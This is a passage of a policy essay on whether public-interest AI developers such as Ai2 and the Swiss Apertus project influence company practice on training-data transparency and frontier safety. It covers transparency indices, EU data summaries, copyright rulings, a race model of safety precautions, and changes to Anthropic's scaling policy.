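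The Index is of little use for comparing companies with public developers because it excludes universities and nonprofits. The closest to an exception was StarCoder, a programming model that received the highest score in 2024. It came from an open research collaboration supported by two companies, Hugging Face and ServiceNow.

### Training data

Companies score badly on training data in every edition, so this conclusion doesn't depend on comparing one year with another.

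Between 2023 and 2024, the average score on the data questions rose from 20% to 34%, but StarCoder's developers were still the only ones to earn points for disclosing the copyright status, licences and creators of their data. The average score for letting outsiders see the data fell from 20% to 7%. The average on labour rose from 17% to 50%, partly because several developers said they used no outside data workers. The average without those developers was 36%, and Stability AI was the only developer that used outside workers and disclosed their wages.

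In 2025 companies averaged 31% for disclosing how they acquired their data. Google and Meta scored 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. The average was 15% for disclosing the data's size, make-up and accessibility, and eight of the thirteen companies scored zero. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals.

IBM earned every available point on training data. Wan and colleagues suggest that its business customers are the reason. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's legal risk when they build it into their own products. IBM advertises its Granite models by warning that some other models were trained on pirated data.

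That looks like market discipline on data sourcing, from buyers with a selfish reason to care. It doesn't always work, since Amazon also sells to businesses and scored 39. There is also no sign that IBM was responding to a public-interest model, as its advertisement is aimed at other commercial developers.

### Weights without a recipe

Developers now commonly release a model's weights, but usually not enough information to rebuild the model. Mozilla checked sixteen notable releases in August 2026, and none came with the data recipe required for open-source AI by the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

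The definition, published in 2024, requires a developer to describe its data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not to release data that it cannot legally share. This is a lower standard than the one Ai2 and the Swiss universities set for themselves, and the sixteen releases still did not meet it. Mozilla says the Swiss model, Apertus, was released with its weights, data and training code, so it was presumably not in the sample.

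Ai2 released its first fully open OLMo model in February 2024. Two and a half years later, releasing fully open models had evidently not become normal practice, though a single check can't show a trend.

### How to tell whether a public model caused a change

A few companies did become more open in some respects, and supporters of public AI could reasonably claim some of the credit. Three things would support their case.

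- *Timing.* The company changed after a public developer set the example, and preferably soon after.
- *Stated reasons.* People at the company credit the example, ideally in internal documents or sworn testimony, where they have less reason to flatter anyone.
- *No stronger cause.* Nothing else that happened at the time explains the change as well or better.

It also helps to check what the company copied. Unlike most open-weight models, Apertus and Olmo have documented data, so a company that followed their example should have documented its own.

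Failing this test leaves influence unproved but does not rule it out. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies seldom explain such decisions. They describe a better way to study influence, which Kogen used in 2022 to examine a ranking of technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the ranking organisation's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. Similar interviews about Olmo or Apertus would be much better evidence than press releases.

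### OpenAI's return to open weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It did not release the training data, and Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company was keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret.

The timing suggests that Chinese competition pushed OpenAI towards openness. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, as Fortune (2025) reported. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority. By August, many Chinese models had followed R1, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S.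 tech is trying to catch up* (2025).

Altman's stated reason supports the same conclusion. He told CNBC that without OpenAI's release the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He said this consideration "loomed large", though it was not the only one (reported in NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances*). The remark was also politically convenient, because the Trump administration had called for American open-weight models two weeks earlier, but Altman had raised the subject in January, before that policy existed.

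There are other explanations for OpenAI's move to open-weight models. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could not fully serve customers who needed to run a model in their own data centre or on a phone, and that an open-weight model would fill the gap. This reportedly mattered more than DeepSeek. The Star's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025) mentioned pressure on OpenAI to live up to its origins as a nonprofit.

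None of these explanations involves a public-interest model. Apertus came out a month after gpt-oss, so it can't have prompted the release. Ai2's models came out early enough to have done so, but OpenAI matched the kind of openness that was winning users for its competitors. Its choice of what to release resembles DeepSeek's much more than Ai2's. DeepSeek publishes weights but says little about its data, and it scored 32 on the 2025 Index.

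The episode is still good evidence that competition can change a company's policy on openness within months. The company released free weights under pressure from free models that were strong enough for customers to switch to.

### Nvidia's training data

Nvidia's Nemotron models are a much better candidate. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, publishes the models' weights and training recipes, and since 2025 it has also published much of their training text. Companies rarely publish training text, because of the legal risk.

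The timing fits, since Ai2 had released Dolma, the data for its first models, in August 2023. Bryan Catanzaro, one of the Nvidia vice-presidents in charge of Nemotron, has also given Ai2 some credit. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026, he said that Ai2 had been "leading the charge" on open research. He also mentioned Marin, Meta's Llama and gpt-oss.

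But Catanzaro gave two commercial reasons why Nvidia does this. The first was that Nvidia has to know how people will train future models in order to design chips for them, and its customers keep much of that knowledge secret. This explains why Nvidia builds models but not why it releases them. The second was that Nvidia's market grows whenever more people build AI, so a dataset that helps a start-up train a model may also sell chips. Catanzaro said Nemotron was "actually a business decision" and not charity.

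Nvidia's interest in selling hardware would probably be enough to explain Nemotron even if Ai2 had never existed. It also explains why companies that sell access to models haven't followed. When Nvidia gives away good training data, it helps its customers, whereas OpenAI would be helping its competitors. Catanzaro said similarly that Nvidia was better placed to be open than some other organisations.

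Ai2 may still have had some effect. Catanzaro said that Nvidia had been "a little gun-shy" about some of these investments and that its understanding of the benefits of openness had evolved during 2025. He didn't say why. Seeing Ai2 publish its data for two years could have contributed, but so could the success of open Chinese models.

Nvidia influenced Ai2 in turn. Nathan Lambert, who was then at Ai2 and conducted the interview, said that Nvidia's datasets were among the few he looked at when revising Ai2's post-training recipe. Nvidia was also helping to fund Ai2. The two organisations were behaving more like partners than competitors, which is not how the Brookings essay expected public models to raise standards.

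Nvidia has continued to release open models. It released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August and describes the whole family as having open weights, training data and recipes (NVIDIA, 2026). Its article *Open Secret* argues that AI should develop on open technologies, as the internet did. However, Nvidia was among the companies that declined to take part in the 2025 Index. Publishing text scraped from the web also doesn't mean that the people who wrote it agreed to its use, so Nemotron is better evidence of progress on disclosure than on data sourcing.

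### What copyright lawsuits change

Lawsuits push companies towards safer data, but Wan and colleagues think current litigation also discourages companies from disclosing what data they use. They cite the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors.

Legal risk can't be the whole explanation, because Nvidia published more data after authors sued it in March 2024 than it had before. Companies also give other reasons. Google told the Index's researchers that revealing its data sources could help people plant harmful text in them. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying only that the information was proprietary.

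The best-documented change in data sourcing at any leading company is Anthropic's, described in Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to the ruling, the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. In 2024, before authors sued, it began to buy printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scan them. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning the purchased copies, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

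The ruling drew on Anthropic's internal records, which show that staff had become less keen on pirated books for legal reasons. The test requires this kind of evidence, and here it identifies the law as the cause. The improvement was also modest. Anthropic stopped relying on piracy but didn't ask authors for permission, and buying one copy of a book earns its author an ordinary royalty at most.

### The European duty to summarise training data

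The European Union's AI Act allows an unusually clear comparison between a legal duty before and after officials can enforce it. Since 2 August 2025, a developer that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to publish a summary of its training data. The summary must describe the sources and explain how the developer respected opt-outs, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rule until a year later, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

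For the first few months, the big companies mostly ignored the duty to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Both published only very brief descriptions of their data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. An article in Tech Policy Press suggested that companies were taking advantage of the Commission's lack of enforcement powers.

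Developers began publishing the summaries as the deadline approached. By mid-2026 Maynard, who compiled a dataset of them, had found summaries for eleven models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft as well as the makers of Apertus. When enforcement began in August, AI Accountability Lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The group later raised its total to 80 in *GPAI Training Transparency*, which also mentions a report that the AI Office was investigating compliance.

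Some of this growth must come from new models and more thorough searching. But OpenAI and Google changed their behaviour shortly before they could be fined, probably because of the threat of fines. Ai2 had been publishing far more about its data for years without prompting them to change.

The law has produced much less disclosure than a public model provides. Developers give the size of their data in broad bands, and nobody could rebuild a model from the information they publish. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had great difficulty finding some of the documents and came across those from Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident.

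Researchers outside the companies deserve some credit for the law. Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on the first Transparency Index when they wrote the Act's disclosure rules. A public model could influence a later revision in the same way, for example by showing officials how detailed a summary can be. But any direct effect of public models on companies will now be difficult to detect, because the 2025 Index matches its questions to the EU's template and its researchers expect the new duty to raise scores.

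### Tools spread more easily than standards

There is much stronger evidence that public projects have influenced the tools companies use. EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind the Common Pile, also maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program that runs different models through the same tests in the same way. EleutherAI lists Nvidia and Cohere among the organisations that use the program internally. The influence is easy to establish in this case because any company that runs the program is using EleutherAI's work directly.

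Using the software has not made these companies more open. Cohere and Nvidia declined to take part in the 2025 Index. Of the thirteen companies in that edition, twelve published test results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the tests. Free software for repeating such tests has existed for years, so cost can hardly be why the others haven't done the same.

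Ai2's Tülu 3 project had a similar effect on training methods. In November 2024 it coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Nvidia now uses the term's initials to label a collection of its own datasets.

Ai2 has a stronger claim to having named the method than to having invented it. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, a model it trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems, and had kept the details secret. Companies may already have been using a very similar method. Ai2's contribution was to publish a version that anyone could follow. Some developers who followed it did not disclose which problems they had trained on.

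A company adopts a good tool because it saves work, and it can use the tool in private. Disclosure has drawbacks for the company and only counts if outsiders can see it. A public developer could use its licence to make disclosure a condition of using its tools. Some free software licences already require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes, and a public dataset could similarly be free only to developers who document the rest of their training data. Ai2 and the Swiss universities instead use a permissive licence for their models, which lets companies use them without disclosing anything. A stricter licence might lead to some disclosure, but many companies would probably use another dataset, and the public project would lose influence over their tools as well.

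## Competition and safety practice at the frontier

Safeguards against misuse and loss of control are the hardest case for the claim that public models can set market standards, since customers can't judge these safeguards and most of them wouldn't be harmed by a failure. Competition might even lower safety standards, because precautions take time and a careful company may fall behind a careless one. If that is right, a public model good enough to compete with companies' models could make AI more dangerous.

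### The race argument

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams race to build an AI powerful enough to transform the world, and only the first to finish matters.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 for none to 1 for full precautions. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

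Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up can let it win and expect s(1 − e). It can also cut its own precautions to just below s − Δ, win the race, and expect almost s − Δ. Cutting pays if es is greater than Δ. The leader can therefore afford precautions of

s = Δ/e

The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/e (capped at 1) before the runner-up has a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.4 and e = 0.8, the leader chooses 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

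If a third team with the same enmity starts halfway between the first two, the lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader can take precautions of only 0.25, and the chance of a disaster rises to 75%. A third team that starts behind the original runner-up leaves the two-team figures unchanged.

More teams make close races more likely. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At e = 1, that raises the average chance of a disaster from 67% to 83%. These percentages illustrate the reasoning and are not forecasts. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

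By this reasoning, a public model a year or two behind the frontier has no effect on the race, but one close to the frontier could make it worse. This complicates the Brookings proposal, because a public model has to be about that good to take customers from companies.

However, a public developer may care less about who wins. The original model gives every team the same e. If the new team has an e of 0.2 instead, it gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake the leader, and the chance of a disaster stays at 50%. OpenAI once made a promise of this kind. Its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first.

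The model has one finish line, whereas companies release new models every few months and can learn from smaller failures. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, although some safety work also makes a product more reliable. There are also no customers, courts or regulators. But the winner in the model loses everything if there is a disaster, while a company whose chatbot helps a stranger commit a crime may lose very little. The model therefore probably overstates how careful developers would be to prevent misuse.

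Evidence that competition weakens precautions is mostly circumstantial. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared documents and news reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and concluded that ethics reviewers can lose influence under competitive pressure while their committees stay in place. But all four companies faced strong competition, so the study can't show how they would have behaved without it.

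### Anthropic's attempt to raise standards

Anthropic is a better test than any public-interest developer of whether a competitor can raise safety standards. Its models are among the best and it has billions of dollars in revenue, so a capability gap couldn't explain a failure to raise standards. Anthropic also set out to influence its rivals and has published its own assessment of the results.

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, the first prominent safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic's policy used if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment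 if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Anthropic (2026) says it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to strengthen their safeguards. It also hoped that frameworks like its own would become industry standards or inform laws.

#### What rivals copied

The frameworks did spread to other companies, as OpenAI published a test version of its own in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Some companies also began screening chatbot inputs and outputs with programs called classifiers, to block help with biological weapons. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

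Anthropic claims some of the credit for other companies' safety frameworks, and the evidence supports this reasonably well. The timing fits, and OpenAI's 2025 framework cites documents from Anthropic and Meta to justify some of its principles. But governments were also pushing companies to publish their safety policies. The British government asked leading companies to do so before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the 2024 summit in Seoul companies promised to publish frameworks.

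OpenAI and Google adopted a practice that Anthropic had shown to be workable. Nothing suggests that they wrote their frameworks because customers were leaving for Anthropic. The early frameworks mostly described what a company would do if its models became dangerous, so publishing one required little of the company until that happened.

#### Exceptions for competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

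In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed how strongly the framework binds the company. They sorted its provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or allow a precaution, and found that it demands no evaluation of any risk. OpenAI's internal safety group can recommend safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions, and the chief executive helped lead it at the time. They read the framework as allowing the chief executive to deploy dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do.

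This is a strict standard, since a company can rewrite any voluntary policy. The provision about rivals still matters, because it gives a careless competitor some influence over OpenAI's safeguards.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development regardless of what others did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

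The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July, lists three situations in which competitors' conduct affects its commitments:

- If Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
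- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first commitment closely resembles the race model, in which a team with a longer lead can take more precautions. The obvious omission is a close race against a careless rival, where the model predicts the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not commit to doing so.

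The third commitment is almost the standard-setting claim in writing, with the limits the economics would predict. Under it, Anthropic follows a rival's example only if the practice is clearly better and no more expensive to copy.

#### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Competition was one of several reasons. Anthropic had put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, so the original approach worked for a while. It then found that it could not clearly determine from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

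The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some later safeguards looked impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting a model's weights from the most capable governments. The report describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

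The July policy describes the main reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

The argument is plausible, but any frontier company could use it, including one that wrongly believed it was more careful than its rivals. It also assumes that a pause would do little to slow the others or persuade governments to act. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported a different worry in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that other companies have little reason to make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

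When Anthropic loosened its pause commitment, it also promised to disclose more. It now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it will grade itself. Disclosure was again easier to sustain than a practice that could delay a product.

Critics went further in November, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the February change. Its signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic's main defence, set out in its policy, is that leaving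 the frontier to less careful developers would be worse. The two sides disagree partly about what to compare Anthropic with, since a company can be more careful than its competitors and still not be safe.

### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reflects both of those judgements. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

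| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of much more powerful AI and its research on how to do so. Anthropic came first overall, but no company did well in this category.

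Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are best known for open-weight models, and their scores average 0.64, compared with 2.32 for the top three. Their free models have put the most pressure on American prices and helped to push OpenAI back towards open weights, but this competition has evidently not required them to publish serious safety plans. The Institute says that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have no published framework, and it attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership.

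Releasing model weights is not the only explanation for the low scores, since xAI, which mainly sells access to its models, scored about the same as the open-weight group. The index also relies on public documents and a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer, so a company that takes precautions without disclosing them will score badly. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute had organised. Even so, weighting the indicators differently would probably not change the broad order much, because the gaps are wide in nearly every category.

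The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and that some had made their new commitments depend on competitors. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in the institute's summary that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

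Meta, however, rose from sixth place to fourth, and five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The timing suggests that the law was at least partly responsible, as it was for the European summaries of training data.

The Institute describes its index as a way to put reputational pressure on companies, to counter incentives that reward profit over safety. Unlike a public model, an index needs no supercomputer or customers. But the four editions published since 2024 have not stopped companies from retreating from their pledges to pause.

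### Company leaders ask for outside limits

By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Institute points out that these endorsements depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

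More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then made a similar request. Their open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his call, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI had just failed the safety index.

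Amodei made the request more concrete in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The race model explains why a company might want such a law. In the earlier example, the leader is ahead by 0.4 and takes precautions of 0.5, while the runner-up takes precautions of 0.1. If a law requires at least 0.5 from everybody, the leader can raise its own precautions to 0.9 and still win, which reduces the chance of a disaster from 50% to 10%. The companies keep mentioning China because a law that does not apply to the runner-up achieves nothing.

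These calls are good evidence that the people running the leading companies do not expect competition alone to make AI safe. If customers rewarded caution, or if rivals reliably copied it, a careful company would have much less need for a law restraining the others.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry's interests, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic can afford evaluators and risk assessments much more easily than a start-up or a university, and a power to block training could keep new competitors out.

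The charge has some force, but parts of the record don't support it. Anthropic's policy recommends that regulators try not to burden smaller developers unnecessarily. The employees who signed the July letter would gain less from keeping rivals out than their companies would, though many probably own shares. A rule can also be needed even if it benefits a company. Whether Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic from competition depends mainly on which developers it covers, so a law that applied only to highly capable models would be easier to defend.

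A more cynical reading is that endorsing an agreement that is unlikely to happen makes a company look responsible without requiring it to change what it does. David Krueger, another of the index's panellists, welcomed the chief executives' gestures but said they were still not telling people how urgent the risk was.

Companies also have a legal reason to want the government involved. Felstead explains that an agreement between competitors to pause development could look like an illegal restriction of output, and that sharing technical details could raise similar problems. He thinks the possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful cooperation, even where a company would win. He proposes official guidance and legal protection for joint safety work, such as testing each other's models and sharing accident reports.

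### Can public models set an example on safety?

Most public-interest developers publish their models' weights, which makes them an odd choice of example for companies that treat their weights as dangerous.

A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. According to the Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release, citing national security. Such an order can work only while the model runs on computers the company controls.

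Defenders of open weights reply that the harm from a release depends on what is already available. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has little reason to choose Apertus when companies give away much stronger models. Open models can also help people defend networks. *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) discusses this possibility alongside their use by criminals. This is a good defence of today's public models because they are weaker than others already available, but it applies less the closer a model is to the frontier.

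A more immediate problem is that OpenEuroLLM released its base model, Prelude, with a warning but no training to refuse dangerous requests. This adds little danger, because Prelude is fairly weak and anyone with the weights could easily remove refusal training anyway. But it makes Prelude a poor example for a company deciding how much safety work to finish before a launch.

#### Bias in Apertus

Apertus has had trouble with social bias. Avoiding such bias is part of the ethical baseline that supporters of public AI have in mind, though it is a separate concern from misuse and loss of control. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports an informal test in which the model described an engineer as a man born in Zurich and a cleaner as a Puerto Rican woman. The article concluded that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems.

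One reporter's test proves little, but the developers' own results also show a weakness in this area. The Apertus technical report scores how well the models detect and handle harmful content in twelve languages, where lower scores are better. In English, both model sizes scored between 57 and 60 on fairness and justice, compared with 39 to 44 on crime and misuse.

A common argument for open models is that outsiders can study their faults and trace them to the data. Researchers value this access. AI Singapore built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus partly because, as its representative Leslie Teo told Swissinfo, research sometimes requires knowing "exactly what data was used and how it was trained". But finding a fault doesn't remove it. In *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, an interview with the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), the AI ethicist Ning Wang observes that stereotyping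 in Apertus "persists despite transparency". Wang attributes this to developers pursuing performance first and leaving inclusion until later, when filters can treat the symptoms but rarely remove the underlying patterns.

#### Safeguards that need a dangerous model

The most basic objection is that a developer can't demonstrate a safeguard on a model that doesn't need it. Anthropic's stricter protections apply to systems that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a weapon capable of causing a catastrophe. Testing those protections on a small model can't show how well they work or how much they would slow down a frontier company.

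A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot demonstrate some safety practices, whatever the model's size. Anthropic's classifiers screen requests that pass through its own service, but anyone running a downloaded model can leave such classifiers out. A developer also cannot show how to protect weights from theft if it gives them to everybody. A public body could demonstrate both screening and weight security by hosting a strong model and keeping the weights private, but it would then lose much of the openness that distinguishes public AI.

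Anthropic recommends that developers of highly capable systems show that nobody has trained dangerous goals into those systems, deliberately or by accident. Researchers can study how such goals arise only if they can see and change a model's training data, as they can with Olmo or Apertus, whose data are open. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering biology text are the same kind of research.

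Public models may not stay harmless for long. Marin's Snowball is about level with OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025, which came out only three months after Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards for a frontier model. Snowball's general ability is weak evidence of its knowledge of weapons, but if public developers keep up their current pace, one of them could have to decide within a year or two whether a model is safe to release openly. Filtering the model's training data, or withholding the model until outsiders had tested it, would require some sacrifice from that developer. It would also be a more relevant example for DeepSeek and Mistral than anything Anthropic does with models it keeps on its own servers, because DeepSeek and Mistral also give up control of a model when they release it.
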